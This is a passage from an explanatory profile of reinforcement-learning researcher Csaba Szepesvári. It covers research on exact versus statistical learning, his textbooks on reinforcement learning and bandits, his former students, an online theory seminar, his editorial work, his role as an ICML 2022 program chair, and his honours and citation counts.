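In *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025), György, Lattimore and two colleagues, all at DeepMind, attribute such failures to the goal of the training. The goal of statistical learning is a low average error on inputs like those in the training data. Exact learning, which Dana Angluin defined in 1988, requires the right answer on every valid input. György and his colleagues argue that reliable deduction needs exact learning, because one wrong step can ruin a conclusion.

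Their simplest example is comparing two whole numbers. Under one rule, the answer is yes if the first number is greater than or equal to the second. Under the other, it is yes only if the first is strictly greater. The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal. If each number has 32 binary digits, about one random pair in four billion is equal. A learner with the wrong rule is therefore almost perfect on average but wrong whenever the numbers are equal. They prove that with fewer than about two billion random examples, any learner has at least a one in four chance of failing on one of the two rules.

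A learner might still happen to favour the right rule from the start, but common neural networks favour neither rule until they are trained on a pair of equal numbers. This is because swapping the two numbers and reversing the answers turns one rule into the other, and these networks treat both changes neutrally. The general theorem is that the more such symmetries a learner has, the more examples it may need.

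Better teaching can avoid this. The authors prove that, for one simple type of learner, a set of at most 130 well-chosen examples is enough for this problem. They also trained a small language model on logic problems with the reasoning written out step by step. The model reached 99.9 percent accuracy on problems from a different generator, far better than without the steps, though still not exact.

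The most serious objection is that nobody may need an exact learner. Existing methods keep improving and might remove nearly all the errors that matter in practice. György and colleagues reply that exactness "becomes a safety concern" as societies give AI systems more freedom to act, since even a rare error could be catastrophic. The objection also holds that where a computer can check the result, as in formal mathematics, the learned part of a system may make mistakes as long as the checker rejects them. They reply that someone or something still has to translate ordinary language into formal statements, and they cite a system that did so correctly 76 percent of the time on familiar kinds of problems and 46 percent on others.

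The second reply is stronger, though it shows only that translation was unreliable in 2025. The problem with the first is that, as the authors admit, it is very hard to prove a large neural network exact. Without such a proof, a user can't tell an exact system from one that fails once in four billion cases.

Such proofs now exist for small systems. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, which cites György and colleagues, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks on records of every step an expert program takes. After training on 250 examples of decimal addition with numbers of at most three digits, a network could add 5,000-digit numbers. The researchers extracted a simple set of rules from the trained network and proved that these rules always add correctly. The proof for the network itself needs further assumptions, which they tested but didn't prove. This supports teaching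 procedures step by step, but the networks worked with symbols on a grid, and the harder problem of ordinary language remains.

### Back to control

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial that returns to adaptive control, which Szepesvári worked on in Southampton. It explains each field to researchers in the other and combines the two on a simulated running robot with six joints. A reinforcement learning algorithm learns how to run, while an adaptive controller adjusts the individual joints. When the researchers changed how the joints responded, the controller restored the old behaviour and the robot could run again without new training. To make this work, they had to alter the controller in a way that removed its theoretical guarantees.

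The tutorial also acknowledges a gap between theory and practice in exploration. Optimistic algorithms have proven regret bounds for small or linear problems, but systems with large neural networks mostly rely on rules of thumb. The authors know of little, if any, work that connects the two.

### Interviews

Szepesvári has talked about these questions on at least two podcasts, but the published notes give mainly topics. With Robin Ranjit Singh Chauhan, the host of *TalkRL*, he discussed bandits, AlphaGo's search rule, the role of reinforcement learning in artificial general intelligence, and "what is timeless". The notes to the Kégl interview are fuller. They describe theory as showing what is possible and how to do it, and its question for reinforcement learning as, in effect, how large the regret must be. According to the notes, one reason the two men went into AI was to understand intelligence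 and themselves. One chapter covers regulation, open source and fear of technology, but the notes don't record his position on AI risk or regulation.

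## What has he done for other researchers, and how has he been honoured?

Szepesvári has taught many people through two textbooks, both available as free PDFs from his *Books* page. *Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) is a short survey of methods. *Bandit Algorithms* (2020), written with Tor Lattimore of DeepMind, is a full introduction to bandit problems. The page also lists his earlier book on adaptive controllers, but only with a link to buy it.

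### A short book of algorithms

On the web page for his first book, *Algorithms of Reinforcement Learning*, Szepesvári writes that he had "selfish reasons" for writing it when the field already had several very good books. He wanted a short book that explained the main ideas behind the best algorithms of 2010, their strengths and weaknesses, and what nobody yet knew about them. The book is about a hundred pages long and describes 34 algorithms. He recommends it to people who want to know the state of the theory behind a particular method, so it probably suits readers with some mathematics better than beginners.

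The book starts with ten pages on Markov decision processes and leaves their theory to an appendix. The first of its two main chapters is about prediction, or estimating how well a fixed policy will do. Suppose the commuter thinks the whole trip takes 30 minutes and the part after the interchange takes 25. One morning she reaches the interchange after 10 minutes and work after another 22. A method called TD(0) updates her estimate for the whole trip as soon as she reaches the interchange, moving it towards 10 + 25 = 35. A Monte Carlo method updates it only after she arrives, moving it towards the actual 32. TD(0) learns sooner but relies on an estimate that may be wrong. TD(λ) mixes the two targets, giving 33.5 when λ = ½.

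The second main chapter is about control, where the learner also has to choose the actions. Szepesvári covers Q-learning and UCB1, as well as actor-critic methods, in which one part of the program chooses actions and another estimates how good they are.

He also put two new results in the book. One is a much better bound on how long a learner needs to explore a deterministic finite Markov decision process. The other shows that when TD(λ) estimates values with a weighted sum of features instead of a table, the estimates it converges to are the exact solution of a simplified model of the problem. Researchers had previously known this only for λ = 0.

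Szepesvári last updated the free PDF in March 2019, but the book still describes the field as it was in 2010, before AlphaGo. Sotetsu Koyamada, who translated it into Japanese, added a short supplement on deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks.

### The bandit book

The publisher recommends *Bandit Algorithms* as a reference for established researchers and a resource for graduate students in computer science, engineering, statistics and applied mathematics. Lattimore and Szepesvári teach the necessary probability theory in the first part, with exercises, so students don't need to know all of it beforehand. In the opening chapter, they mention news recommendation, pricing, ad placement and the tree search in AlphaGo as uses of bandit algorithms.

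The book covers three main settings, including the stochastic and the Bayesian. In the stochastic setting, each option has fixed odds, like the commuter's bus and tram. In the Bayesian setting, the learner starts with probabilities for what the average rewards might be and revises them after each trial.

The adversarial setting drops the assumption of fixed odds, so an opponent may choose the rewards. UCB1 can then fail badly because it has no randomness. If there are two options, an opponent who knows the rule can predict the learner's next choice and give that option a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 1. After 100 rounds the learner has earned nothing, while one of the options would have earned at least 50 if chosen every time. A learner can protect itself by choosing partly at random.

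John Tsitsiklis, who wrote one of the early convergence proofs for Q-learning, predicted that the book would "become a standard reference". Cambridge University Press quotes him on its sales page, which is likely to include only favourable reviews, but he knows the subject well.

### Former students and fellows

Lattimore was a postdoctoral fellow in Szepesvári's group from 2014 to 2016. The group's page, *Team*, lists 18 former postdoctoral fellows and research associates, and seven of them are now professors of some rank. Sandra Zilles, a fellow from 2007 to 2009, is a professor and Canada Research Chair in computational learning theory at the University of Regina. Barnabás Póczos, who was in the group from 2007 to 2010, is an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon University. András György is a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind in London, where Lattimore also works.

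Levente Kocsis is on the same list, for 2005 and 2006, so he was a postdoctoral fellow under Szepesvári when they devised UCT. He is still at SZTAKI, now as a senior researcher.

The page names only two former doctoral students. Alex Ayoub, whom Szepesvári supervised with Dale Schuurmans, finished in August 2026 and became a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Zoltán Szamonek gave up his doctorate in Budapest and went to Google. The page omits at least two others, Péter Torma, who worked with Szepesvári on tracking objects in video, and Gábor Bartók, whom Szepesvári thanks as "my PhD student" in the errata to *Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

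A separate list names eight former master's students. Three of them went on to doctoral programmes elsewhere, and Connor Stephens, who finished in 2023, now works on designing biological molecules at Lila Sciences.

Some former members went on working with him. Sharan Vaswani left in December 2021 for Simon Fraser University, where he is now an assistant professor, and dblp lists a 2025 paper by him, Szepesvári and others. The group's members later found good jobs in several countries. It is unclear how much of that was due to Szepesvári, since some arrived with a doctorate and a record of their own, and three of the people named here work for the same company as he does.

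### A seminar on Tuesdays

In April 2020, when the pandemic had stopped researchers from meeting in person, Szepesvári started an online seminar on reinforcement learning theory with Gergely Neu and Ciara Pike-Burke, then both at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. According to Amii's *RL Theory Seminars* (2020), the first talk was on 28 April and the original programme ran only until mid-June, but the listing *RL theory virtual seminars*, which names the three as organisers, includes a talk on 7 July. In June, Niao He spoke about Q-learning, the main algorithm in Szepesvári's thesis.

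Anyone can watch on Google Meet without registering, or see the recording on YouTube. A speaker presents recent work for 50 minutes, followed by ten minutes of discussion. The organisers choose the speakers and admit that their own tastes influence the choice, but they take suggestions by email. A larger group of co-hosts has helped guide the discussions, including Lattimore and two other former fellows, David Janz and Johannes Kirschner.

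The seminar has outlasted the lockdowns by years. One talk covered a paper from October 2025, and the organisers still advertise a session roughly every Tuesday, now at 6 pm UTC. The regular schedule probably matters most to researchers far from the big centres, who would otherwise have to travel to a conference to ask the authors a question.

### Editing journals

Szepesvári was an action editor at the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* by about 2020, according to the author's note that the bookseller Abbey's gives for *Bandit Algorithms*. An action editor chooses reviewers for a submitted paper and decides, or recommends, whether the journal should publish it. His undated university biography still lists the post, along with a similar one at *Foundations and Trends*. The biography calls him a fellow of the AI association AAAI, so he must have written or revised it in 2023 or later.

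Amii's profile also lists him as an associate editor of *Mathematics of Operations Research*. The profile mentions the book from summer 2020 and describes him as working for DeepMind in Edmonton, so it was probably written between 2020 and the closure of that office. He may have given up the post since, as the later biography omits it. In 2021 he was also a guest editor of a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* on reinforcement learning for real life.

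### Choosing the papers for ICML 2022

His largest job of this kind was at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where he was one of three program chairs, with Stefanie Jegelka and Le Song (ICML, *The Thirty-Ninth International Conference on Machine Learning*, 2022). The conference ran in Baltimore from 17 to 23 July, and György, Kirschner and Ayoub also helped to organise it.

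In computer science, a conference paper is usually the final publication, and one at a leading conference can count for as much as a journal article (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). Program chairs therefore have considerable influence over careers. They make the final decisions on which papers to accept and which of those get a longer talk, and they rule on accusations of plagiarism.

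The three chairs couldn't read thousands of papers themselves, so much of their influence was in the rules they set for everyone else. In 2022, reviewers wrote the assessments, and a meta-reviewer weighed them and recommended a decision. A senior meta-reviewer then checked the work of five or six meta-reviewers. The chairs' slides, ICML's *How to be a good meta-reviewer?* (2022), give an average load of 18 papers per meta-reviewer, which implies about 310 meta-reviewers.

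That year the conference changed its rules in two important ways. First, it reviewed papers in two phases. Every paper went to two reviewers, and if both were negative and the meta-reviewer agreed, the conference rejected it at once. The remaining papers got one or two more reviewers, who couldn't see the earlier reviews until they had written their own. ICML's author information (2022) adds that decisions in both phases were final.

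Each paper rejected in the first phase saved at least one review, which could go to a paper with a better chance. But authors whose papers were rejected early had no opportunity to answer a mistaken review. The chairs tried to limit the harm by telling meta-reviewers to recommend early rejection cautiously, and only when both reviewers wanted it. The PLDI conferences on programming languages instead let authors reply first.

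According to *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (2022), ICML had already used two phases in 2009 but dropped them in 2011, apparently because so much of the work was manual. The AI conference AAAI made a newer version work in 2021, and ICML adopted it a year later.

Second, reviewers gave no scores and had to describe a paper's strengths and weaknesses in words. A meta-reviewer couldn't simply average three numbers, and the slides rule out "majority of reviewers vote X" as a reason for a decision. But reviewers were giving scores again by 2026, judging by the average of about 3.3 that Kim and colleagues report.

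Paper Copilot's *ICML 2022 Venue Overview* lists 5,630 submissions and 1,233 acceptances. A forum thread, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*, lists 1,235 acceptances, but the acceptance rate is about 22 percent either way. The chairs, including Szepesvári, had set no quota. They told meta-reviewers that accepting a weak paper would hurt the conference a little, but less than rejecting a good one. The rate was almost the same as in 2021 and rose to 28 percent in 2023, under other chairs. By 2026 the conference had 24,661 submissions, more than four times as many as in 2022.

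### Honours

Besides the Test of Time Award for UCT and the CIFAR chair, CIFAR's profile lists five honours.

| Year | Honour | Awarded by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Inspirational Instructor Award | Interdepartmental Science Students' Society, University of Alberta |
| 2014 | Excellent Paper Award | ICML |
| 2014 | Best Paper Runner-Up Award | Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) |
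| 2019 | Fellow | European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS) |
| 2023 | Fellow | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) |

CIFAR doesn't name the two 2014 papers, and its list has nothing after 2023. Only the 2012 award came from students. The fellowships recognise a career, while each paper award reflects the opinion of one conference in one year. Amii's profile also lists him as a Senior Member of the IEEE, the engineers' association, without giving a year.

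### Counting citations

In his biography, Szepesvári says his work has been cited over 35,000 times. That figure, like the list of editorial posts there, dates from 2023 or later and may now be out of date. By early 2025, dblp listed 45 journal articles and 220 conference papers by him, plus 143 preprints and similar items, many of them earlier versions of the same papers.

The citation count is good evidence that many researchers know his work, but it is weak evidence of his own share in it, because nearly all of his recent papers have several authors and every citation counts in full for each of them. Researchers also cite textbooks for results that other people proved, and they cite work they are correcting, as Shah and colleagues did when they pointed out the gap in the proof for UCT.
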